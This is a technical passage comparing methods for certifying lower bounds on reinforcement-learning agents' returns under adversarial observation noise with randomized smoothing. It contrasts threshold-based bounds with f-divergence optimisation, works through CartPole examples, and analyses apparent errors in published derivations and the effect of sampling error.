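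Bounding each *time step* separately, by contrast, can give a much weaker certificate. For CartPole, Kumar and colleagues bound the expected reward at each step and add the results. This loses nothing there, because the agent earns the point for step t exactly when its return is at least t, so bounding the 200 steps is the same as bounding the 200 thresholds. The two methods differ in a two-step game where the agent earns a point at each step with probability 0.5, independently. For r = 0.5, adding the bounds for the two steps gives 2 × 0.309 = 0.617. The return is at least 1 with probability 0.75 and at least 2 with probability 0.25, so the threshold-based certificate is G(0.75) + G(0.25) = 0.689. The per-step bound is lower because it lets the attacker use the whole budget at each step.

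### A shortcut for normally distributed returns

When returns follow a normal distribution, the integral has a simple answer. Call their mean μ and their standard deviation τ. In the one-step game, the return is then μ − τW, and an attack that raises W by r lowers the average to

μ − rτ

An attack of size r, measured in standard deviations of the noise, therefore lowers the expected return by at most r standard deviations of the return. Returns with a minimum and a maximum are never exactly normal, but the formula is a good approximation when both limits are many standard deviations from the mean. If an agent averages 150 out of 200 with a standard deviation of 12, its certificate for r = 0.5 is about 144, compared with 113.9 from the mean-only bound.

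Insurers arrived at the same formula when pricing risk. Wang (1999), in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, applied the curve Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + α) to the threshold probabilities of an uncertain payment and used the mean of the result as a risk-adjusted price. For an asset, α is negative and the curve is G. Wang (2002) notes in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* that this transformation shifts the mean of a normal distribution by α standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged. *The Wang transform and option pricing* gives the general rule that transforming the threshold probabilities of an increasing function of a normal variable has the same effect on the function's mean as shifting the variable.

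The shortcut can give too high a bound when returns are skewed. Suppose the agent's shortfall from 200 has a mean of 25 points and is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average return is 175 and its standard deviation is 13.3, so the shortcut gives 168.3 for r = 0.5. The worst attack multiplies the average shortfall by exp(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.284, which lowers the average return to 167.9. The shortcut is useful for a quick estimate, but a certificate should therefore come from the threshold probabilities.

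## Certificates found by optimising over nearby distributions

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu et al., AAAI 2024) presents a method called ReCePS. It searches for the lowest average return under any distribution of episodes close enough to the clean one, rather than bounding threshold probabilities one by one.

The idea comes from work on image and audio classifiers. Earlier smoothing proofs each handled a particular kind of noise, such as normally distributed noise. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) replaced the attacker with a limit on f-divergence so that one argument could cover any kind. A new kind of noise then needs only a new formula for the limit. Mu and colleagues apply this method to reinforcement learning, with whole episodes in place of noisy images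 and the return in place of the classifier's output.

### Replacing the attacker with a divergence limit

Each adaptive attack produces its own attacked distribution q, and finding the average return under q requires running that attack against the agent. Nobody can do this for every attack, and the set of resulting distributions has no simple description.

The theorem on adaptive attacks offers a way round this, because it limits how far any of these distributions can be from p. If ε_D is the limit for the chosen f-divergence, we can search every distribution that satisfies it:

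minimise E_q[J] subject to D_f(q‖p) ≤ ε_D

This larger set also contains distributions that no attacker could produce. Including them can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid bound, though it may be pessimistic.

The limit ε_D is different from the attacker's budget B, although Mu and colleagues write ε for both in their main formula. Suppose the CartPole agent scores 200, 100 or 0 with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and that σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, so r = 0.5. The total variation limit is then 0.197, which gives a bound of 135.5. Using the budget of 0.1 as the limit would give 155. This is not a valid certificate, because an attack within this budget can lower the average return to 150.75 in the one-step game with the same clean returns.

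To solve the problem, write z for the ratio q/p of an episode. A value of z = 2 means that the attack makes the episode twice as likely. The average return under attack is then a weighted average over clean episodes, E_q[J] = E_p[zJ], and the task is to choose the weights:

minimise E_p[zJ] subject to z ≥ 0, E_p[z] = 1 and E_p[f(z)] ≤ ε_D

The objective is linear in z and the constraints are convex, so the problem is convex and any local minimum is global.

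It is enough to consider weights that depend only on the return. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses to protect jointly trained models against poisoned data. The inequality states that processing two distributions in the same way never increases the f-divergence between them. If we give all episodes with the same return their average weight, the expected return stays the same and the divergence cannot rise. For the agent above, the only unknowns left are the weights for returns of 200, 100 and 0. If returns can take any value in a range, there are still infinitely many unknowns.

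### From infinitely many unknowns to two

Lagrange multipliers turn constraints into prices. Let ν > 0 be the price of divergence, and let θ be the price of total probability that differs from 1. The combined objective is

L = E_p[zJ] + ν(E_p[f(z)] − ε_D) + θ(1 − E_p[z])

For weights that satisfy the constraints, the second term is at most zero and the third is zero, so L is no higher than the average return. If we minimise L over all non-negative weights, including those that break the other two constraints, the result cannot exceed the minimum we want.

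This new minimisation is easy. Collecting the terms that contain z gives

L = θ − νε_D − E_p[z(θ − J) − νf(z)]

The weight of one episode no longer affects the best weight of another. For each return we only have to make the expression in square brackets as large as possible, which is what the convex conjugate of f measures:

f*(y) = max over x ≥ 0 of [xy − f(x)]

The largest value of the expression in brackets is νf*((θ − J)/ν). So for every distribution q within the limit,

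E_q[J] ≥ θ − νε_D − ν E_p[f*((θ − J)/ν)]

Mu and colleagues write θ as ν(η + ε_D), which turns the right-hand side into their formula:

max over ν > 0 and η of ν[η − E_p f*(η + ε_D − J/ν)]

They reach it through a theorem that Ben-Tal and Teboulle published in 2007 in a paper on measuring financial risk.

Only two constraints link different episodes, and each needs one multiplier, so we can optimise over ν and θ instead of infinitely many weights. Once ν and θ are fixed, an episode's weight depends only on its return.

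The inequality holds for every ν > 0 and every θ, so certifiers can choose the two numbers by any method. A poor choice makes the bound looser but still valid. Mu and colleagues choose ν and θ using 1,000 sampled episodes and then evaluate the formula on 10,000 fresh ones.

The best pair gives exactly the minimum over the divergence set. This follows from Slater's condition, which requires some distribution to have a divergence strictly below the limit. The clean distribution meets this requirement because its divergence from itself is zero. Any looseness in the final bound therefore comes from replacing the attacker with a divergence limit, not from solving the dual problem.

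### Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared limits

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, f(x) = x ln x, the limit is r²/2 and the conjugate is f*(y) = exp(y − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero eliminates θ and leaves a search over one number:

max over ν > 0 of −ν ln E_p[exp(−J/ν)] − νr²/2

In the worst-case distribution, an episode's weight is proportional to exp(−J/ν), so each one-point drop in return multiplies the weight by the same factor. For the example agent with r = 0.5, the best ν is about 137. Each 100-point drop then multiplies the weight by 2.07, and the certificate is 144.2. Setting ν to 100 would give 141.9 and setting it to 1,000 would give 48.5, which are valid but weaker bounds.

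The freedom to choose ν and η badly also limits the harm from an error in the published algorithm. In both the preprint and the conference version, the step that chooses the two numbers adds up f* over the M sampled episodes without dividing by M. The correct objective is

ν[η − (1/M) Σᵢ f*(η + ε_D − Jᵢ/ν)]

Li, Panda and Xiang repeat the omission in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, leaving out the division has the same effect on the choice of ν as adding ln M to the limit. With M = 1,000, the limit would rise from 0.125 to about 7.0. Moving all the probability to returns of 0 gives a divergence of only ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, so the program would return a bound close to zero. Both algorithms take an average in their final step, so the result would be valid but useless. Working code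 presumably includes the division.

For the chi-squared divergence, f(x) = (x − 1)² and the limit is exp(r²) − 1. The conjugate is y + y²/4 for y ≥ −2, and −1 for lower values of y. If the clean returns have mean μ and standard deviation τ, the bound is usually

μ − τ√(exp(r²) − 1)

The example agent has μ = 175 and τ = 53.6. For r = 0.5, the square root is 0.533, so the bound is 175 − 28.6 = 146.4. For small r, the square root is close to r, so the bound approaches μ − rτ, the certificate for normally distributed returns.

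The worst-case weight now falls linearly as the return rises, from 2.74 at a return of 0 to 1.75 at 100 and 0.75 at 200. With a larger r or a different distribution of returns, the line can drop below zero at the highest returns, although weights cannot be negative. The short formula omits this constraint. Its bound is still valid in such cases, but the full dual gives a higher one.

### Total variation and the lowest possible return

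Total variation uses f(x) = ½|x − 1|, whose graph is two straight lines, so the penalty for adding probability to an episode is ν/2 per unit, however much probability the episode already has. With the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, the penalty per unit rises as the episode gains probability.

A constant price causes a difficulty in the dual. Adding a unit of probability to an episode with return J lowers the rest of the objective by θ − J. If that gain exceeds ν/2 for even one possible return, the search can profit without limit by adding more and more probability there, and the bound drops to minus infinity. The conjugate shows the same thing:

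f*(y) = max(y, −½) for y ≤ ½, and f*(y) = ∞ for y > ½

The condition (θ − J)/ν ≤ ½ must therefore hold for every return that can occur. It is hardest to satisfy at the lowest one, which is why the dual for total variation comes with a constraint:

θ ≤ ν/2 + (lowest possible return)

Raising θ never lowers the objective, so the best choice is the largest value the constraint permits. With a as the lowest return, the certificate becomes

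a + max over ν > 0 of (E_p[min(J − a, ν)] − νε_D), where ε_D = 2Φ(r/2) − 1

For the example agent, the best ν is 200, and the certificate is 175 − 200 × 0.1974 = 135.5. The worst-case distribution moves a probability of 0.197 from returns of 200 to returns of 0. This certificate is almost the same as the 135.1 from the Lipschitz limit.

Both versions of the paper by Mu and colleagues print the total variation limit as 2Φ(ε/2σ² − 1), with σ squared and the 1 inside the brackets. For σ = 0.2 and a budget of 0.1, that expression equals 1.197, but total variation cannot exceed 1. With no attack, it equals 0.317 when it should be 0. Li and colleagues prove the correct form, 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1.

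The constraint on θ makes the total variation certificate depend on the worst possible return, however rare. For example, if an agent scores 200 in 80% of episodes and 100 in the rest, the certificate for r = 0.5 is 180 − 100 × 0.1974 = 160.3. If the agent also drops the pole immediately in one episode in a million, its clean average hardly changes, but the certificate falls to 140.5, because the search can now move a probability of 0.197 to a return of 0. The Kullback–Leibler certificate stays at 158.0, because making such a rare episode common would far exceed the divergence limit.

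A sample of 10,000 episodes would probably contain none of these failures. Mu and colleagues write the constraint with min(J(τ)). A program that computed this as the lowest sampled return would use 100 and report 160.3, which the proof does not support. The known floor a, which is 0 for CartPole, is safe to use.

### The hockey-stick divergence

Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence for their main experiments, with

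f(x) = max(x − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0)

For λ ≥ 1, the attacker can make any episode up to λ times as likely without paying for it. Beyond that, the price per unit is constant, so the conjugate is again finite on only part of the line:

f*(y) = λ max(y, 0) + max(1 − λ, 0) for y ≤ 1, and f*(y) = ∞ for y > 1

This time the constraint is θ ≤ ν + a. Since a larger ν only increases the charge νε_D, the best choice is ν = θ − a. For λ ≥ 1, the certificate is then

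max over θ of θ − (θ − a)ε_D − λE_p[max(θ − J, 0)]

where ε_D = Φ(r/2 − (ln λ)/r) − λΦ(−r/2 − (ln λ)/r)

In the worst-case distribution, episodes with low returns become λ times as likely, and an additional probability of ε_D goes to the lowest return. All of this added probability comes from the highest returns.

The certificate depends strongly on λ. For the example agent and r = 0.5, the best θ is 200. At λ = 1 the hockey-stick divergence is total variation, and the bound is again 135.5. At λ = 2 the divergence is at most 0.026, and the bound is 200 × (1 − 0.026) − 2 × 25 = 144.8. The best λ, 1.57, gives a bound of 148.45. The theorem on adaptive attacks limits all hockey-stick divergences, so a certifier can search for the λ that gives the highest bound, as Mu and colleagues do.

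The figure of 148.45 is also the mean-only bound for this agent. When θ equals the ceiling b, max(θ − J, 0) equals b − J, so the formula depends on the returns only through their mean. Choosing the best λ then gives the best bound obtainable from the mean alone. For agents that rarely reach the ceiling, a lower θ can give a better bound, and the certificate then uses more information about the return distribution than its mean.

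### How the choice of divergence affects the bound

The table shows the worst-case distribution for each divergence at r = 0.5, and the certificates at r = 0.5 and r = 1. The hockey-stick row uses the best λ for each r, which is 1.57 at r = 0.5 and 1.92 at r = 1. Without an attack, the three returns have probabilities 0.800, 0.150 and 0.050, and the average return is 175.

| Divergence | Return 200 | Return 100 | Return 0 | Certificate, r = 0.5 | Certificate, r = 1 |
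|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.603 | 0.150 | 0.247 | 135.5 | 98.4 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.604 | 0.234 | 0.162 | 144.2 | 107.3 |
| Chi-squared | 0.601 | 0.262 | 0.137 | 146.4 | 104.7 |
| Hockey-stick, best λ | 0.625 | 0.235 | 0.140 | 148.5 | 112.0 |

The chi-squared certificate is higher than the Kullback–Leibler one for r = 0.5 but lower for r = 1. Its limit grows exponentially with r², from 0.284 at r = 0.5 to 1.718 at r = 1, while the Kullback–Leibler limit only rises from 0.125 to 0.5. Total variation gives the lowest certificate here, but it gave a higher one than Kullback–Leibler, 160.3 compared with 158.0, for the agent whose score was always either 200 or 100. Each certificate is valid, so a certifier who knows the clean distribution can compute all of them and keep the highest.

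The ranking of divergences also varies for classifiers. In *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, Hayes (2020) compared the largest perturbation that each divergence can certify under normal noise. Total variation came close to the tight guarantee of Cohen and colleagues when the top class had a probability near one half, but fell further below it at higher probabilities. For example, in a two-class problem with a top probability of 0.6, total variation certifies a radius of 0.251σ, chi-squared 0.202σ and the tight guarantee 0.253σ. At a probability of 0.99, the radii are 1.32σ, 1.80σ and 2.33σ.

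Hayes also reports that chi-squared always certifies more than Kullback–Leibler, but this comes from a missing factor of one half. Hayes gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two normal distributions as r² instead of r²/2, even though the paper's formula for the related Rényi divergence leads to r²/2. The error makes the Kullback–Leibler radii too small by a factor of √2, though still valid. With the correct value, Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared certify the same radius for two classes, σ√(−ln(4p(1 − p))), where p is the probability of the top class.

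An attacker could not produce any of the four worst-case distributions in the table. By the theorem on adaptive attacks, an attack with r = 0.5 can raise the probability of a return of 0 from 0.050 to at most 0.126. The searches raise it to between 0.137 and 0.247, because limiting a single divergence does not rule this out. As a result, all four certificates for r = 0.5 are lower than the threshold-based certificate of 150.75.

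## Which bound is tighter when the distribution of returns is known

The standard example is a CartPole agent that scores 200, 100 or 0 with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, under an attack with r = 0.5. The threshold-based certificate is 150.75, which is tighter than the best certificate from any of the four divergences, 148.45. Mu and colleagues, however, argue that direct optimisation generally gives "either equivalent or more stringent bounds", and they treat the method of Kumar and colleagues as a special case of their own.

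A single counterexample refutes a general claim about which bound is tighter, but it does not show where the argument fails or whether part of it still holds. This section compares the two methods assuming that the clean distribution of returns is known exactly, so sampling error does not affect the comparison.

### The argument of Mu and colleagues

Their Theorem 2 is meant to express the threshold method in the language of optimisation. Take thresholds g₁ < g₂ < … < gₙ strictly between a and b, and let sᵢ be the clean probability that the return is at least gᵢ. To shorten the formulas, write u(x) = η + ε − x/ν for the argument of the conjugate f*. Apart from a stray ν in the last term, the theorem gives this bound:

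max over ν > 0 and η of ν[η − (1 − s₁) f*(u(a)) − Σᵢ (gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ) sᵢ f*(u(gᵢ)) − sₙ f*(u(gₙ))]

Here f* is the conjugate for the hockey-stick divergence. This bound differs from that of Kumar and colleagues, which applies G to each sᵢ. The curve G contains everything that the theorem on adaptive attacks establishes about events. Theorem 2 does not use G and accounts for the attack only through ε, the limit on a single divergence.

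Theorem 2 looks more like the dual of the optimisation method, applied to binned returns. Its outer weights fit that reading, since 1 − s₁ is the probability of a return below g₁ and sₙ is the probability of a return of at least gₙ. The middle weights do not fit, because the probability of a return between gᵢ and gᵢ₊₁ is sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁, but the theorem uses (gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ)sᵢ, which is a width in points multiplied by a probability. In the standard example, with thresholds at 50, 100 and 150 and g₄ taken as 200, the weights add up to 135.85 instead of 1.

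With the middle weights corrected, the expression is the optimisation-based bound for an agent whose returns have all been rounded down to the nearest threshold. Because f* never decreases as its argument rises, rounding returns down cannot raise the bound. The inequality that Mu and colleagues want therefore holds for the corrected expression, but it only compares their bound with a coarser version of itself. In the standard example, with the best λ, the coarser version gives 117.4 and the full version gives 148.45. The bound of Kumar and colleagues at the same three thresholds is 119.1, which is higher than the 117.4 from the expression meant to represent it.

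The published derivation takes another route. With S(x) for the clean probability of a return of at least x, and leaving out the factor ν, it runs:

η − [(1 − s₁) f*(u(a)) + Σᵢ (gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ) sᵢ f*(u(gᵢ)) + sₙ f*(u(gₙ))]

= η − [S(a) f*(u(a)) + Σᵢ S(gᵢ) f*(u(gᵢ)) + S(gₙ) f*(u(gₙ))]

≤ η − f*(S(a) u(a) + Σᵢ S(gᵢ) u(gᵢ) + S(gₙ) u(gₙ))

= η − f*(η + ε − [a S(a) + Σᵢ gᵢ S(gᵢ)]/ν)

= η − E_p[f*(η + ε − J/ν)]

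(Mu and colleagues put an expectation sign in front of every line after the first, but nothing in those lines is random until J appears in the last.)

The opening equality omits the widths gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ and replaces 1 − s₁ with S(a). In the standard example, 1 − s₁ is 0.05, but S(a) is always 1 because every return is at least the floor.

The derivation uses Jensen's inequality, which requires non-negative weights that add up to 1. Here the weights add up to more than 1 for every agent, because S(a) alone is already 1. This matters for the hockey-stick divergence because its conjugate, f*, is infinite for arguments above 1. In the standard example, with a single threshold at 100, λ = 2, ν = 1,000 and η + ε = 0.6, the weights are 1, 0.95 and 0.95, and the arguments are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted sum of the conjugates is 3.1, but the weighted sum of the arguments is 1.55, where f* is infinite.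 The derivation would then imply that η − 3.1 is at most minus infinity, which is impossible.

The next equality collects the η + ε terms and treats their weights as if they summed to 1, and the last one replaces a fixed number with the random return J. This substitution would be wrong even if every weight were correct. The fixed number would then be the average of the rounded returns, and replacing an average with the random quantity itself cannot lower the expected value of a convex function. The last line would therefore be no higher than the one before it, but it must be at least as high for the argument to hold.

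With fine enough thresholds, the repaired fourth line is the certificate of an agent that scores exactly 175 in every episode, and its best value is 175. Jensen's inequality then implies that the first and last lines are both at most 175, but it doesn't determine which of the two is larger.

### Why no bound from the returns alone can be higher

The general claim would fail even with a better derivation. The optimisation-based certificate depends on the clean returns only through an average of f*, and on the attack only through a divergence limit determined by r. Two agents with the same clean distribution of returns therefore get the same certificate at the same r, however different their tasks are.

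One of the tasks with the standard distribution is the one-step game in which an attack with r = 0.5 lowers the average return to 150.75. A certified lower bound of 151 would be false for this game. So no valid method that uses only the clean returns and r can certify more than 150.75 here, even if it takes the best bound from many divergences.

The same argument works for any distribution of returns, because a game of this kind exists for each one. It also extends from one step to 200, because we can add 199 steps whose observations and actions have no effect on the reward.

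Kumar and colleagues published the game for classifier scores and a single-threshold version for reinforcement learning. Applying the game to optimisation-based certificates is a deduction from those results, not a published theorem. The deduction relies on normal noise and an l2 budget, the setting in which G is exact.

Direct optimisation can give a higher bound than a sum over coarse thresholds, as in the comparison above (148.45 against 119.1). Placing a threshold at every distinct return removes that advantage, so a better worst-case analysis does not explain the higher bounds that Mu and colleagues report in their experiments.

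### One divergence gives one tangent line

The two methods look unrelated on paper, one adding up probabilities and the other searching over distributions. For the hockey-stick divergence, though, they turn out to be the same calculation with different curves. (The formula for the line below is standard in differential privacy. Its use to compare the two certificates is again a deduction.)

Write ε_λ for the limit on the hockey-stick divergence at λ. The limit says that no event A has an attacked probability above λp(A) + ε_λ. Apply this to the complement of an event with clean probability s, and the event's own attacked probability must be at least

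L_λ(s) = 1 − ε_λ − λ(1 − s)

As a function of s, this is a straight line with slope λ. It is tangent to G at s = Φ(r/2 + (ln λ)/r) and lies below G everywhere else. At small s the line drops below zero, and we can cut it off at zero there because probabilities cannot be negative.

Now take the hockey-stick certificate, the maximum over θ of θ − (θ − a)ε_λ − λE_p[max(θ − J, 0)]. The average shortfall E_p[max(θ − J, 0)] is the integral of 1 − S(x) from a to θ, so the certificate is

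a + max over θ of ∫ₐ^θ L_λ(S(x)) dx

As x rises, S(x) falls and the line falls with it. The best θ is therefore the point at which the line reaches zero, or b if it never does, and the certificate becomes

a + ∫ₐᵇ max(L_λ(S(x)), 0) dx

This certificate is the threshold-based one with G replaced by one of its tangents, cut off at zero. The tangent is never above G, so this certificate is never above the threshold-based one.

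In the standard example the best λ is 1.57, and the tangent touches G at s = 0.875, the rescaled average return. The agent's two threshold probabilities lie on either side of that point:

| Clean probability s | Worst-case curve G(s) | Tangent at λ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.874 | 0.860 |
| 0.80 | 0.634 | 0.625 |

Each threshold probability applies to an interval of 100 points. The gaps of 0.014 and 0.009 therefore lower the bound by 1.4 and 0.9 points, which add up to the difference between 150.75 and 148.45.

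This line reaches zero at s = 0.402. Both of the agent's threshold probabilities are well above that, so the cut-off has no effect, and averaging the line over all thresholds gives its value at the average probability. The result therefore equals the mean-only bound, 200 × G(0.875).

When the cut-off does bind, the tuned hockey-stick can give a higher bound than the mean alone. Suppose an agent scores 200, 100 or 0 with probabilities 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. Its average is 115 and its mean-only bound is 75.6. The best tangent now touches G at s = 0.95 and is below zero at s = 0.20, so a return of 200 counts only as 100 and the certificate is 87.4. The threshold-based certificate is 96.4 because it also includes the lower bound from G of 0.09 on the probability of scoring 200.

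These cases are typical. The tangent at the average return gives exactly the mean-only bound, even without the cut-off, so the bound from the best λ is always at least as tight as the mean-only bound. It is never tighter than the threshold-based certificate.

### Using several tangents at once

A convex curve is the pointwise maximum of its tangents, so imposing the hockey-stick limit for every λ at once recovers G. This duality is well known in differential privacy, where the curve is usually written as a function of α = 1 − s. *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) uses the convexity of the curve in that form to show that it lies below its chords. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that a trade-off curve is equivalent to an infinite collection of simpler two-parameter guarantees, and gives a lossless conversion for the Gaussian case. *Sharp Composition Bounds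 for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) illustrates this equivalence with supporting lines under the curve. Each two-parameter guarantee contributes two lines rather than one, because it must hold in both directions between a pair of data sets.

A finite number of lines is enough when the return takes finitely many values. In the standard example, the tangent to G at s = 0.95 has λ = 2.01, and the tangent at s = 0.80 has λ = 1.34. Used alone, the first gives a certificate of 144.6 and the second gives 146.9. If the search must satisfy both limits, its minimum is 150.75.

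We can even get this result from a single f-divergence, provided that we build it for the agent in question. Take

f(x) = max(x − 1.34, 0) + max(x − 2.01, 0)

The two hockey-stick limits are 0.0975 and 0.0257, so the limit on their sum is 0.123. Minimising the average return under this one constraint again gives 150.75. The two terms have equal weights because the return intervals, 0 to 100 and 100 to 200, are equally long. The optimisation method is therefore not inherently looser than the threshold method. Its bound is looser when the shape of f does not suit the distribution of returns, and when f does suit it, the search repeats the threshold calculation less directly.

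### When the two methods agree

A tuned hockey-stick matches the threshold-based certificate whenever the return takes only two values and the lower one is known to be the lowest possible, as in one-point Pong. All thresholds between the two values then have the same clean probability, so a single tangent can touch G at that probability.

The hockey-stick bound depends on the lowest return assumed in the search. For the agent that scores 200 or 150 with equal probability, the threshold-based certificate is 165.4. A hockey-stick search also gives 165.4 if its lower limit is set to 150, the agent's lowest possible return. If the limit is CartPole's general floor of 0, the search gives at most 150, because the bound must allow for the attack creating some episodes with a return of 0.

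The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives equality in a different case, normally distributed returns. With mean μ and standard deviation τ, the average of exp(−J/ν) is exp(−μ/ν + τ²/2ν²), and the dual reduces to

max over ν > 0 of μ − τ²/2ν − νr²/2

The best ν is τ/r, which gives μ − rτ, the same bound as the threshold-based certificate for normal returns. The bounds are equal because the search and the attack on the one-step game lead to the same worst case, a normal distribution of returns shifted down by r standard deviations with its shape unchanged.

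The next table compares the bounds at r = 0.5. "Standard" is the usual example. In "mostly 100", the return is 200, 100 or 0 with probabilities 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. In "all or nothing", it is 200 with probability 0.875 and otherwise 0. "Normal" has approximately normal returns with mean 150 and standard deviation 12. All have a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 200.

| Certificate | Standard | Mostly 100 | All or nothing | Normal |
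|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 135.1 | 75.1 | 135.1 | 110.1 |
| Total variation | 135.5 | 75.5 | 135.5 | 117.1 |
| Mean-only | 148.5 | 75.6 | 148.5 | 113.9 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 144.2 | 91.7 | 136.7 | 144.0 |
| Chi-squared | 146.4 | 89.6 | 139.7 | 143.6 |
| Hockey-stick, best λ | 148.5 | 87.4 | 148.5 | 137.0 |
| Threshold-based | 150.8 | 96.4 | 148.5 | 144.0 |

No divergence gives the highest bound in every column. The tuned hockey-stick bound is about four points lower than the Kullback–Leibler bound for the mostly-100 agent and seven points lower for the normal one, but clearly higher for the all-or-nothing agent. Mu and colleagues tune λ but use only the hockey-stick divergence in their l2 experiments, so they could have certified a higher return for some agents with the same framework.

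The Lipschitz bound, the average return minus a constant times r, is the lowest in all four columns. In the picture of G, it replaces the curve with the line s − r/√(2π). This line is parallel to the total variation tangent and slightly below it, so the Lipschitz bound never exceeds the total variation bound. It can, however, be higher than the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared bounds. For an agent that scores 200 or 0 with equal probability, at r = 1, the Lipschitz bound is 20.2, the Kullback–Leibler bound is 9.6 and the chi-squared bound is 0.

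Much of the looseness comes from using the same constant slope for every agent. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the maximum slope of a smoothed probability depends on the probability's value. The maximum is 0.399 per unit of r at 0.5, but only 0.206 at 0.875. On the scale of Φ⁻¹, the transformed probability can fall by at most 1 per unit of r, whatever its value. Using this limit instead of the constant slope gives the mean-only bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − r).

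### What more information could add

To certify a higher return than the threshold-based bound does, a method needs a measurement that rules out the one-step game. For image classifiers, researchers have tried the gradient, which measures how quickly the smoothed probability changes as the input moves away from the clean image.

Levine and colleagues derived the best bound that uses both the value s and the size of the gradient. They first find the number c that satisfies

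φ(Φ⁻¹(c + s)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(c)) = σ × (size of the gradient)

where φ is the bell curve itself, the density of a standard normal variable. The attacked probability is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c + s) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r)

If the gradient is the steepest compatible with s, then c = 0 and the bound is G(s), because the worst case for G is a half-space, which has exactly this gradient. A smaller gradient rules out the half-space, and the worst case is then a slab between two parallel planes, with failures on both sides.

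For s = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the ordinary bound is 0.634. If the gradient is zero, c is 0.1 and the bound rises to 0.745. Levine and colleagues still call the largest achievable benefit relatively small, and treat this as a negative result because their bound is tight. They note that a classifier with s = 0.6 and zero gradient has a slightly smaller certified radius than one with s = 0.8 under the ordinary bound. Their formula gives radii of about 0.68σ and 0.84σ, but the ordinary bound gives only 0.25σ for s = 0.6, so "small" seems to understate the benefit in this extreme case. On a two-dimensional test problem, however, they found only marginal gains at most points, mainly because the ordinary certificates were already fairly tight.

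Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) independently derived the same l2 certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. They show that its radius is never smaller than the ordinary one and equals it only when the classifier is linear. They also prove that a function smoothed with normal noise is completely determined by its value and all its derivatives at a single point. Using more derivatives never shrinks the certified region, and using all of them would make it exact for a two-class problem. This means that certificates are limited by how little information about the smoothed function they use rather than by smoothing itself.

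Measuring more can take many samples. Levine and colleagues estimate the gradient by multiplying the classifier's output by the noise that produced it and comparing pairs of samples. This requires a number of samples proportional to the number of inputs, and they used 100 million for images of 49 pixels. For the estimator of Mohapatra and colleagues, the number grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A CartPole episode has 800 inputs, which might be manageable. Kumar and colleagues' version of Freeway has about 1.8 million, from 250 frames of 84 × 84 pixels. Levine and colleagues also designed a modified noise scheme in which the number of samples required does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs, and it gave slightly better certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

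A more basic obstacle in reinforcement learning is that the bound of Levine and colleagues can fail against an adaptive attacker, as it does in the game with two pushes. Neither group considers adaptive attackers, so this example is also a deduction. The probability of winning that game is one half without an attack, and shifting either reading by a small fixed amount does not change it to first order, so the gradient is zero. For s = 0.5, r = 0.5 and a gradient of zero, the formula of Levine and colleagues gives a bound of 0.449. This is correct for attackers who fix both perturbations in advance, but the adaptive attacker lowers the probability of winning to 0.309.

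The ordinary gradient does not capture this attack because it measures only the response to fixed shifts. Against the adaptive plan, the probability of winning initially falls by 0.399 per unit of r. This is the steepest rate possible at s = 0.5, and at this rate the second-order bound returns to G(0.5) = 0.309. A second-order certificate for whole episodes would therefore have to bound the response to every adaptive plan, and there is a different plan for each way the attacker can react to the episode's history.

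## Sampling error, computing cost and the published comparison

Nobody knows a real agent's distribution of returns exactly, so a certifier samples it by playing episodes without an attack. The certificate must allow for the chance that this sample was lucky. For the standard agent, this allowance lowers the certificate by about four to five points with 10,000 episodes, which is more than the 2.3 points between the exact threshold-based certificate and the best hockey-stick one. A method with a looser formula could therefore give higher certificates in practice if it lost less to sampling error.

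### Estimating the threshold probabilities

The natural estimate of S(x) is the fraction of sampled episodes with a return of at least x, written Ŝ(x). Kumar and colleagues allow for its error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all thresholds at once. With m episodes and a confidence of 1 − α, no Ŝ(x) is wrong by more than

c = √(ln(2/α) / 2m)

For 10,000 episodes, c is 0.0136 at 95% confidence and 0.0163 at 99%. The certifier subtracts c from every Ŝ(x), replaces any negative result with zero, and applies G to the resulting values.

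If the standard agent's sample matches its true probabilities, 0.95 and 0.80, the band at 99% confidence lowers them to 0.934 and 0.784. For r = 0.5, the certificate then falls from 150.75 to 145.4.

A lower bound needs only the lower side of the band, so ln(1/α) can replace ln(2/α), which reduces the 99% margin to 0.0152. Sun and colleagues use this one-sided form for their probability guarantee. With 1,000 episodes at 95% confidence, their margin is 0.0387. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

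The band has the same width everywhere, although probabilities near 0 or 1 can be estimated much more precisely than those near one half. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error of Ŝ(x) is 0.005 at a true probability of 0.5 but 0.001 at 0.99. Clopper–Pearson limits lie closer to the estimate where the standard error is smaller. The lower limit is the value of S(x) at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a small, chosen probability.

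Each Clopper–Pearson limit covers a single threshold, so for CartPole, Kumar and colleagues divide their 5% error probability equally among the 200 time steps, which gives each limit a confidence of 99.975%. The probability that any of the 200 limits is wrong is then at most 5%, even though they all come from the same episodes. Kumar and colleagues found that this gave slightly better certificates than the band.

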